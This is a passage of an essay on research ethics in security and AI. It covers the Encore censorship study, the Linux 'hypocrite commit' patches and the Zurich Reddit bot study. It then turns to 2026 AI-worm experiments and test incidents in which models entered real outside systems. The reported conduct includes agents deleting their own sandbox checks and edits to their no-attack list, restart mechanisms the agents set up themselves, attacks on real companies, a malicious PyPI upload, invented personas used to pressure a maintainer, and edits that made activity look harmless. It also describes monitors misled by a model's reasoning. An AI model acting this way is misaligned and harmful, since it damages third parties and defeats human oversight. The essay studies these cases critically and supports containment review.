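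Georgia Tech's board said informally before the launch that Encore was not human-subject research. The researchers asked again after sceptical comments from a conference, and that September the board officially declined to review the project. Princeton's board took the same view when Feamster moved there. Both boards reasoned that Encore did not collect or analyse personally identifiable information. The risk to visitors, however, came from information that a censor might collect. Narayanan and Zevenbergen note that the people who wrote the definition of human-subject research probably did not anticipate an experiment that causes somebody else to gather data about a person.

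SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks, accepted the paper in 2015 but printed a statement above it. In the statement, the programme committee, which chooses the conference's papers, said it endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. It wanted future guidelines to forbid experiments that expose users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm without informed consent, and it doubted that most people living under censorship would have agreed to take part. Yet it wrote that it would have rejected the paper unread if the researchers had not consulted their boards. The boards had said only that the project was outside their remit, but that response counted in the paper's favour.

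Burnett and Feamster gave several reasons for not asking visitors for consent. They would have had to explain, in many languages, how browsers request content from other sites, and would have collected far fewer measurements. They also argued that consent would not have made anyone safer and might have left visitors unable to truthfully deny responsibility for the request.

The point about deniability is partly convincing, although Narayanan and Zevenbergen reply that deniability may not help someone in a country without fair trials. The claim that consent would not have made anyone safer is less convincing. Consent lets the people in most danger decline, even though it does not reduce the risk to those who agree. A journalist in Tehran whom the police already watch knows much better than a researcher in Atlanta whether she can risk a suspicious request.

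The researchers could also easily have been more open. They told visitors to Encore's own page about the measurements and let them opt out, but told other website owners, in the instructions, that site owners probably had no duty to inform anyone. They could have required those owners to show a prominent notice, like the cookie notices on European sites.

Encore's measurements also added little new knowledge, since they confirmed blocks that were already well known, such as YouTube's in Pakistan, Iran and China. That was a fair way to show that the method worked, but the team could have done it with only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter from the first day. For about seven weeks, before the team cut the list to a few sites, Encore exposed visitors to a danger that was not necessary for the published results.

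### The Linux patches

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system used around the world. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, and experienced developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent maintainers patches that each fixed a small bug but were meant to introduce a more serious one, to see whether anyone would notice.

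Wu and Lu (2020) describe their safeguards in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. Each patch changed fewer than five lines. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to use the patch and supply a correct one. They wrote that no bad patch had gone beyond email.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior developers, later checked this. *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Lu, 2021) reproduces its report. The board found that the researchers had sent four patches for the study under two invented names, one of them "James Bond". Maintainers caught or ignored the three faulty patches. The fourth entered the kernel's code but was harmless, because its author had misunderstood how that part of Linux worked and had written a valid patch by mistake. The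 researchers asked about this patch only after the maintainer had accepted it. If it had been faulty, the safety of Linux users would have depended on how quickly somebody read an email.

Wu and Lu had not gone to a review board beforehand because they did not think they were doing human research. They argued that they were studying how the Linux community handles patches and had collected no personal information. After they announced in November 2020 that IEEE S&P (2021), a leading security conference, had accepted their paper, a group of security professionals and academics wrote to the chairs in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* that the study had experimented on open-source developers. The chairs asked Wu and Lu to consult their university's board, which ruled that the study was not human-subject research, and the paper stayed in the programme.

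That ruling is much harder to defend than the ones on Encore. The researchers wrote to people, deceived them and studied their replies, which sounds like interaction in the ordinary sense. The study also fails Garfinkel's test. Encore could have worked very well with robots that opened web pages at random, but a machine that accepted patches at random would have revealed nothing about how well maintainers spot bugs. In the board's defence, the conference's committee later examined the documents and concluded that the researchers had not given the board enough detail about the experiment.

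Wu and Lu admitted that they had wasted maintainers' time and said they could not find a better way. One reviewer, believing the sender was a beginner, explained how to correct a faulty patch, and the sender ignored him. Some people thought the outrage was exaggerated. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader called it absurd to invoke codes written for medical experiments, and noted that his own employer sent staff fake phishing emails to see who clicked. Another replied that somebody senior would have authorised those. Wu and Lu could likewise have asked one or two of the kernel's leaders for permission and agreed with them on a way to block the patches, without telling anyone else. The conference's committee suggested a safer alternative, a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project.

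The researchers also broke the Linux project's rules by submitting patches under false names. Contributors must agree to a legal statement about where their code comes from, and the kernel's developers do not normally accept anonymous work. The review board's ruling could not exempt the researchers from these requirements.

The study also affected many people who had no part in it. In April 2021 a member of the same research group sent some poor-quality patches from an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, suspected another experiment. He asked developers to stop accepting patches from the university and to review everything it had already contributed. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reported that more than 80 developers joined the review. They found that 349 of 435 changes were correct and 39 still needed fixing.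 Most of the rest were already fixed or no longer mattered.

The suspicion turned out to be wrong. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that both the earlier and the new patches were honest attempts to fix bugs. Kroah-Hartman's ban was therefore unfair to the university's other contributors, but it was understandable. After people from the university had lied about who they were, maintainers could not tell which of its patches to trust, and they had reason to doubt any newcomer with a Gmail address.

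The department suspended the research on 21 April and promised to investigate how it had gained approval, according to a statement quoted in Silas (2021), *Re: Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper five days later, before the conference committee could vote on retracting it. The Linux developers recommended that the university appoint an experienced developer to check patches before anyone sent them, and warned that the university's work would get "a chilly reception" until it did.

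### The Reddit bots

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview to test whether AI could change people's minds. On this Reddit forum, people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum has 3.8 million members, and the researchers' bots posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that some bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

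Nobody disputed that the Reddit study was research on people, and the university's ethics committee had approved it. But the forum's moderators said the researchers changed the plan afterwards. Notebookcheck reports that the committee had approved arguments based on values, whereas the moderators said the bots went on to tailor arguments to whoever had started the discussion, using that person's personal attributes. If so, the change made the study considerably more intrusive, because people who post an opinion on a forum don't expect replies based on a computer's profile of them.

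According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers read each comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful or unethical. They could do this because 1,700 comments over four months is only about 14 a day. Few AI agents are supervised this closely. The checks did not help much here, because the researchers saw nothing wrong with inventing a rape survivor.

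The instructions to the AI also included the false claim that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to iAfrica. The researchers presumably wrote this because the model might otherwise have refused. To know what an AI study will do, a committee should therefore read the prompts as well as the plan.

The researchers knew that the forum banned AI-generated comments. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that when they finally told the moderators about the study, they apologised for breaking the rule but said the study was important enough to be justified "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The ethics committee had no power to waive the rule, because the university did not run the forum.

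The strongest point in the researchers' favour is that it is useful to know how well AI can manipulate opinion, since people who use it for that will not ask permission. Their draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote them. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers to debate with partners who might be human or AI. The volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users. That would have weakened the result, but hardly enough to justify deceiving people about rape. Users whose minds changed may still hold opinions based partly on invented personal experiences.

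The moderators told the forum's members about the study in April 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation," according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The university initially stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). After Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action, the university said the results would not be published and that it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

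### What conferences now require

Computer scientists publish their most important work at conferences, so conference organizers can require ethical standards that a review board might not apply. After the Linux case, IEEE S&P announced an ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of its scientific merit. Approval from a university board would not exempt a paper from this review.

The USENIX Security Symposium, another leading conference, went further for its August 2026 meeting. Every paper had to include an ethics analysis on a separate page (*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, 2025). In *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*, a university lecture, Li (2026) says the main requirement is that authors consider everyone the research might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself. For each, they must explain the possible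 effects of doing the research and of publishing it, now and in the future. According to USENIX, every author also had to confirm individually that the paper complied with the conference's terms.

For the Linux study, such an analysis would have had to cover the maintainers who read the patches, everyone who runs Linux, and honest contributors from the same university. Wu and Lu had thought about the first two groups. If they had also thought about their colleagues, they might have foreseen that the kernel developers could stop trusting the whole department.

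There is little evidence that these rules change what researchers do. The best source is *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a 2026 study by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues of ethics rules at the four top security conferences. They read 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 members of the field. When USENIX Security first made an ethics section compulsory, for 2025, it rejected over 20 per cent of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Authors will now have to write the section, but they may not plan their experiments differently. Some interviewees feared that too many rules would lead people to have an AI model write the ethics section.

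Hantke and colleagues also found that more and more papers mention ethics. They caution that the growth might come from fields that have always discussed ethics, such as research on how people use security software. A better measure would be how many teams dropped or redesigned an experiment because of the rules, but teams do not publish papers about experiments they abandon.

Encore is limited evidence that outside criticism can work. Its researchers cut their list of websites after they began talking to an ethics expert, and asked for a formal board review after a conference's reviewers raised doubts. The expert's advice came while the experiment was running, when it could still protect visitors. Conference reviewers normally see a paper after the experiment is over, and Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out that rejecting it then cannot undo harm already done. Conferences also have no power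 over researchers who publish elsewhere or, like the Zurich team, don't publish at all.

Hantke and others therefore suggested in 2024 that security researchers register their plans before they start, as medical researchers do. Dirksen and colleagues built on this by proposing "Federated Review Boards" to carry out the early review. Reviewers who knew how Linux accepts patches could have told Wu and Lu in July 2020 to ask the kernel's leaders first.

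## AI worms built in laboratories, 2026

In 2026, several research teams built or tested worms directed by AI models. Encore, the Linux patches and the Reddit bots had affected people who had not agreed to take part, but these teams meant to affect nobody outside their experiments. Such studies don't need consent from outsiders as long as the worms stay contained, so the main ethical questions are how good the containment is and who checks it.

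The fullest account is *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), by a team led from the University of Toronto. It describes a worm that generates a separate attack for each computer it reaches. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so computer owners can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses. The Toronto worm runs on an AI model that anyone can download (an open-weight model) and that fits on a single GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models. The worm doesn't need an account with an AI company, so no such company could cut it off. The researchers built it because nobody knew whether such a worm was already possible.

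### The test network

The worm ran in FakeCorp, an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines set up as servers, office computers and small internet-connected devices. The researchers gave each machine at least one security flaw of a kind found in real companies. In each of 15 runs, they started one copy of the worm and let it operate on its own for seven days. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and put working copies of itself on 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first.

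The worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer spread within minutes. It is slow because it has to query its model hundreds of times for each target. A reviewer who took a day to answer a question could still affect an experiment like this one.

FakeCorp was easier to attack than a real company. Every machine had a flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus software, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also wrote tools that did much of the copying for the model. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88 per cent of the targets it had broken into.

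In the main runs, the researchers also supplied the computing power. The worm's copies sent their queries to a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the virtual machines. In separate tests, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine with a GPU in 22 of 32 attempts.

### Why the limits had to be outside the worm

The researchers gave the worm a list of addresses it must not attack, such as those of machines they might use for monitoring. Each copy checked the list whenever it chose a target. At various points in the experiments, the agent found the list and removed the address it was planning to attack.

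Another safeguard made each copy check that it was inside a virtual machine before it started work. A bug in the check made copies shut down on two operating systems even though they were in virtual machines. On several occasions the parent copy read the error message, found the file responsible, deleted the check and got the new copy running. Nobody had told it to do this. As far as the paper shows, the agent treated the safeguard like any other fault that stopped a copy from running, and was not trying to escape.

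Manor Askenazi's organisms in Tierra had also lost a built-in instruction to quit, but through random mutations over many generations. An AI agent can remove a safeguard the first time it gets in the way, because the agent can read the code and work out what it does.

In two runs the agent also set up a copy to restart if somebody stopped it. The researchers had not asked for this either, and they removed the restart mechanisms when they found them.

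Guan and colleagues concluded that containment must be enforced from somewhere the agent cannot reach, writing that "agent-controlled code must never be trusted to enforce its own sandbox." They put the controls in the hypervisor, the software on the physical server that creates the virtual machines and handles everything they send and receive. A worm can gain full privileges inside a virtual machine and still have no control over the hypervisor.

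The principle also applies to much weaker models. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gave a small model a list of three household devices and told it to refuse requests for any others. When Saxton asked for the garage light, which was not on the list and did not exist, the model issued a command to switch it on. The mistake was harmless because the model was not connected to anything. Saxton concluded that something outside the model has to check each command against the list.

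### Four layers of containment

The Toronto team used four layers, all run from outside the virtual machines:

1. A filter blocked traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule specifically allowed it.
2. A substitute for the internet supplied software that the researchers had downloaded beforehand. The worm could install ordinary programs as if it were online.
3. A further block stopped the laboratory's own servers from contacting the internet, in case anything got past the first two layers.
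4. A permit service had to approve each copy before it started, and refused requests from outside the test network. This was meant to prevent accidents, such as a researcher starting the worm on a laptop.

One program continuously checked that the rules were intact, and another repaired settings that had changed. If a check failed, the permit service refused all requests until the fault was gone.

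The layers were not equally strong. Guan and colleagues say the permit service would not stop a malicious person, who could delete the permit request from the worm's code. Part of the permit layer, including the check that the agent removed, ran inside the worm. The first filter let web traffic through by design, so the second and third layers had to keep that traffic inside the laboratory.

An escaped copy of the Toronto worm could have done real damage because, unlike Tierra's organisms, it could run on ordinary computers and was built to attack them. To escape, it would have had to find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used, well-maintained software. This was unlikely, since the researchers had seen it use only known types of flaw in ordinary programs and operating systems.

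Guan and colleagues could have made an escape from the virtual machines even less likely. They acknowledge that their hypervisor was less hardened than those of large cloud companies, partly because they needed to run Windows and use GPUs. Giving a virtual machine direct access to a GPU weakened the barrier further. After the experiments, the team found a gap in its rules that would have let a copy of the worm with full control of a virtual machine send one-way messages, under a false address, to a few services on the hypervisor. The gap was minor and the researchers report no breach, but it was there throughout the reported runs. An outside reviewer might have noticed it before the first run.

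### The copy that the researchers missed

In one run the researchers accidentally packaged the worm with a configuration file containing administrators' passwords for the FakeCorp machines. The agent found the passwords and shared them with its other copies, and the worm began to spread much faster. At 80 hours the researchers tried to stop the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and set off a second wave.

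The passwords worked only inside FakeCorp, and the team left this run out of its main results, but it is still relevant to anyone planning a similar experiment. At Xerox 48 years earlier, the people removing Shoch and Hupp's worm were sure they had cleared it from every machine, but machines kept crashing.

The Toronto researchers were much better placed than Shoch to stop every copy at once, because they controlled the hypervisor and could presumably have paused all 33 virtual machines. If this run used the shared GPUs, cutting off access to them would also have left every copy without a model to direct it. Guan and colleagues do not explain why they stopped the copies individually. Their four containment layers kept the worm inside the laboratory, but none was a way to halt every copy.

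The episode also shows that people may have less time to stop an AI worm than its usual speed suggests. The worm was normally slow because it had to work out an attack on each target, but once it had the passwords, it could log in instead.

### Checking the worm's own records

Each copy of the worm sent a record of its plans and actions to a central database. But the worm could rewrite its own code, including the part that kept these records. A copy that deleted the wrong lines might stop reporting or report things that had not happened. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments had already removed markers from its logs.

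The Toronto team therefore based its published figures on both the records and two further checks. After each run, a separate program logged in to every virtual machine and looked for running copies of the worm and traces of copies that had stopped. Another test, from the hypervisor, checked whether the worm had gained full control of a machine.

The program inspected the machines only after a run. This is a good way to make the results reliable, but it gave the researchers less help during the run. At hour 80 they needed a complete list of live copies and evidently did not have one.

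### Who reviewed the work

Guan and colleagues write that before publication they sought guidance through a university process "spanning appropriate offices". They told university officials how sensitive the experiments were so the officials could help defend the equipment against intruders. They also told several Canadian government bodies about the threat from AI worms. According to the paper, these conversations influenced the containment, the plans for sharing the code and what they decided to publish.

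These efforts were serious and went well beyond anything Shoch or Cohen recorded. But the paper does not show that anyone approved the experiment before it began. The researchers do not name the offices or say whether any of them could have refused. "Before public release" could mean before the first run or a month before the paper came out. The researchers mention an "ongoing containment strategy", which suggests that some of the conversations took place during the work. They also write that new institutional processes had to be designed for this kind of research, so the university probably had no suitable procedure when they started.

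The government was also connected to the project. Part of the funding came from a grant in partnership with Canada's defence research agency and the software company ServiceNow, where one of the researchers worked. Some of the organisations with an interest in the project's safety therefore also had an interest in its results, though this does not mean that anyone gave bad advice.

The paper does not mention an ethics review board. A board might have found little to review, since the worm attacked virtual machines and the researchers were not studying people. The AgentWorm paper, published in March 2026, says that ethics board review did not apply to its experiments. That is probably correct under the usual definition of human-subject research if a worm stays on the researchers' own machines. But a worm that escaped could harm many people, and most boards have no members who can assess the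 security of a hypervisor. If an ethics board is the wrong body to review such an experiment, the university needs to find another one.

Guan and colleagues included an ethics analysis modelled on the one that the USENIX Security conference requires. They identify the research team, the public and other researchers as stakeholders, and say that the public relies on the containment. Yet the only possible negative effect they list is that criminals might use their methods. They do not estimate how much damage an escaped copy could do, which a reviewer would need to know before allowing the first run.

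### What the Toronto team withheld

The published paper gives the results, the worm's general design and a detailed description of the containment. The researchers left out many of the worm's tools and parts of its decision-making procedure, and they did not name the AI model. They also avoided improvements that would mainly have helped the worm hide, so it does not try to remove traces of its activity.

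Only the team has access to the code and experimental data. The university is setting up a process to vet other researchers who apply to use the code for defensive work. The team also plans to release the test network, without the worm, so that others can study defences.

Withholding the tools makes the central claim harder to check. Guan and colleagues argue that a small model could direct a worm because the software around it supplied the right information at the right time, but that software is most of what they have withheld. Outside readers cannot tell how much of the 88 per cent success rate in copying is due to the model and how much to the researchers' tools. Vetted access would solve this if the university admits people who doubt the results as well as people who want to build on them.

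Withholding the details can only partly protect the public, because criminals can still learn from the paper that a free model and one GPU are enough, which may encourage some to try. The researchers judged that defenders needed the same information. This seems reasonable, because a company that believes AI worms are years away has little reason to repair old flaws quickly.

### Anthropic's television boxes

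In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study of whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman ran several tests, some on real hardware and some on simulated devices, and concluded that small models might be only months away from being able to spread this way.

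The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided one AI model among them, since no single box had enough memory. According to Saxton, the model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 100-token answer would take more than four minutes. The test showed that a model could run on such hardware, but did not examine whether it could spread. Anthropic had bought the boxes, so it did not need anyone else's permission to use them.

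*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a spreading test in which researchers planted a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. A firewall separated the computers from other networks. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to complete the whole sequence.

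Anthropic did not test the hardest step, breaking in, because the simulated devices accepted remote commands without a password. The researchers therefore called their results an upper bound and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized the experiment. He pointed out that Anthropic's own software had started the AI programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the targets had no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and he argued that even then it had not demonstrated what its title suggested.

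Kurtzer's criticism is fair when applied to the forecast, because a model that can copy itself to an open machine may still be unable to get into a closed one. However, many household devices are nearly as open as Anthropic's simulated ones. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, had infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android television boxes.

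Leaving out the break-in also made the experiment safer, because Anthropic could study how a model copies itself without building a worm that was good at attacking computers. The Toronto team did build one, and its university now has to guard the code for as long as it exists. Researchers studying self-copying should consider whether they need a working attack.

Zhou and Freeman expected a real worm of this kind to double every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about 1,000 in a month. People would have time to respond, but they could not switch the worm off from a central point. The Anthropic team suggested that internet providers could look for large files moving between devices that do not normally communicate, and quarantine the infected ones. This would not depend on the worm's code, but it would also cut off the devices' owners.

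A test by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, covered a much larger area. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that a model copied itself from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each. Each successful move took about 50 minutes on average. Palisade warned that national borders would make a rogue agent very difficult to shut down. Borders also complicate experiments. The Toronto team could put one barrier around all its machines, but a team with copies in four countries needs a reliable way to shut down each machine remotely.

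### Proposals for common standards

Guan and colleagues recommend that experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the science. They want minimum requirements for isolating the network, monitoring the agent and stopping it. They call for shared rules on which details researchers should withhold, and for ways to give vetted researchers access to those details. They suggest learning from biologists, who already review research that could help somebody make a weapon, and from security researchers, who warn a product's maker before publishing a flaw.

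A separate review of containment would be the most useful of these changes. Guan and colleagues do not say when it should happen, but it needs to come before the first run, like the early review that Dirksen and colleagues proposed for security research.

The reviewer should also ask for a demonstration. The researchers could put a harmless program on all 33 machines, let it copy itself a few times, and show that they can halt every copy without relying on the program to stop itself. This would take very little work compared with building the network, and it might well have revealed that stopping copies by hand was unreliable.

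Guan and colleagues built their own network because they found no existing one that was secure, realistic and fast enough. DETER was an earlier model for part of what they needed. American researchers built this closed network in the 2000s for security experiments, including some with live malware. Researchers had to apply to its operators and describe their project before using it.

DETER dates from long before AI models that need powerful GPUs, so the Toronto team could not simply have copied it. But the operators of a shared facility can refuse to run an experiment more easily than a team working in its own laboratory, because they did not write the worm and do not need the experiment to succeed. The Toronto team plans to release its test network, which would give other researchers the equipment, but they would still need to find an independent person to operate it.

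## AI models that entered outside systems during tests, 2026

AI companies that tested their models' hacking skills in 2026 were less careful than the Toronto team, which expected its worm to attack anything it could reach and built its barriers accordingly. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models in a hacking test had escaped from an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests, and by 9 September it had reported four incidents in which its Claude models got into outsiders' computers.

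These tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, called the flag. Testers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that they can measure what the model can do. Only the test environment and the model's training then protect everyone else.

### The four incidents

Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, says that one outside company built all four exercises. Anthropic's July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), names that company as Irregular. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems the model could attack.

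- In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times. It also got into an outsider's system, changed settings there and read one person's personal information.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs. It downloaded users' data and, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user's account.
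- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model got into another organisation's system and downloaded files. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public website that supplies programmers with Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that were checking new packages for malware. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

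Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three of the incidents, the earliest from April, among 141,006 runs. It notified the three organisations on 27 July but was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report. The other two had not noticed the incidents.

The search relied on AI agents and missed a batch of records. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The owner heard about it about seven months late. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

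### Evidence that the models discounted

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (a tendency in the model to act against its developers' intentions). It reasoned that the models had been told there was no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real computers as simulated ones. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

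Anthropic now blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. In its reasoning early in the run, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, and then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Researchers later showed each result from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly wrote that it was dealing with real systems in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

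The researchers also replayed the moment before the model settled on its plan. When they added clearer signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the model took the next step outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time either way. Telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

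Reminders to stay within the exercise quickly became less effective. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the researchers reminded it immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when they reminded it three steps earlier. The original run had almost 1,900 steps, so an operator can hardly rely on one sentence at the start of a prompt to remain effective for that long.

Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but wrongly inferred that it had agreed to take part, because the exercise network could reach it and the name matched. When researchers interrupted the run and asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they asked who had given it, the model always answered that nobody had. An explicit note from the operator forbidding access stopped it completely.

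The July report had praised the internal research model for stopping on its own. According to the September report, however, when researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, for up to ten steps each time, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If every stretch of ten steps gave an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that the model was still going after *k* stretches would be 0.945^*k*, which falls to a half after about 12 stretches, or 120 steps. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

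Anthropic found no sign in these four incidents that a model had tried to hide its actions, work with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. This is partly reassuring, because anyone who read the records could see what had happened. But Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when researchers told it that its operators would not see them, against 13 per cent otherwise. Tools for examining the model's internal activity also suggested doubts that it had not written down, although Anthropic considers that evidence weak.

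### What a reviewer could have caught

A reviewer with no knowledge of how AI models work could easily have found the containment failure by trying to open a public web page from the test machine. The same reviewer could also have searched for the fictional company's name, checked that the exercise was still solvable after 24 hours, and tried the command for giving up.

The last check may be important because when researchers replayed the internal model's run with a working way to abandon the task, the model quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

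The failure of judgement was much harder to foresee, though it was easy to measure once someone had thought of the right test. Anthropic audits its models before release, but it had never given one a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built such an exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs.

Anthropic had one warning sign in advance. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting defeat when a task was impossible. It released the other version, which its employees found much more usable but which did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving out those exercises a mistake. An outside reviewer could have questioned the choice but might well have agreed with it, because the difference in scores was within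 the usual variation.

Newer models behaved better in the same exercise but still needed containment. Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. They did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The Toronto team's rule that an agent must never enforce its own sandbox applies to these tests too.

Monitoring has a similar weakness if it relies on the model's explanations. Anthropic checked whether one of its existing AI monitors would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The same reasoning might also mislead a tired human reviewer.

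### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident in the same month. It had deliberately connected the models to the internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

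In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The Linux maintainers who received Wu and Lu's patches also dealt with a sender who lied about their identity, but in the Mythos 5 case the testers had not planned the deception.

Anthropic's finding of no concealment does not cover this incident. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others, and later agents used accounts it had left behind.

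AISI noticed the problem much sooner than Anthropic had. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, its security staff saw unusual data leaving a test system and ended every run within an hour. But they caught it through general network monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online. It admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. A reviewer who asked why the agents needed the whole internet could have suggested a more limited alternative, such as the Toronto team's offline stock of software.

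Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, together with an independent report from AISI. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two reports differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. If the models behaved better because they recognized the tests, their good results are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

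### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a test. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The Information reported that the model also changed the company's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement brief and vague. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

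Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again in tests run by Irregular. As with Opus 4.7, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google said the incidents caused no damage and were not misalignment (*Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, Xinhua, 2026).

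In July, Anthropic reached a conclusion similar to Google's, then abandoned it after weeks of replaying the runs. Google may be right about its own model, but outsiders can't judge that until Google publishes comparable work.

### What the companies owed the owners

All three companies and AISI said that they or their partners had informed the people affected. AISI also worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. Owners of affected systems need this information quickly because they may need to change passwords and repair damage.

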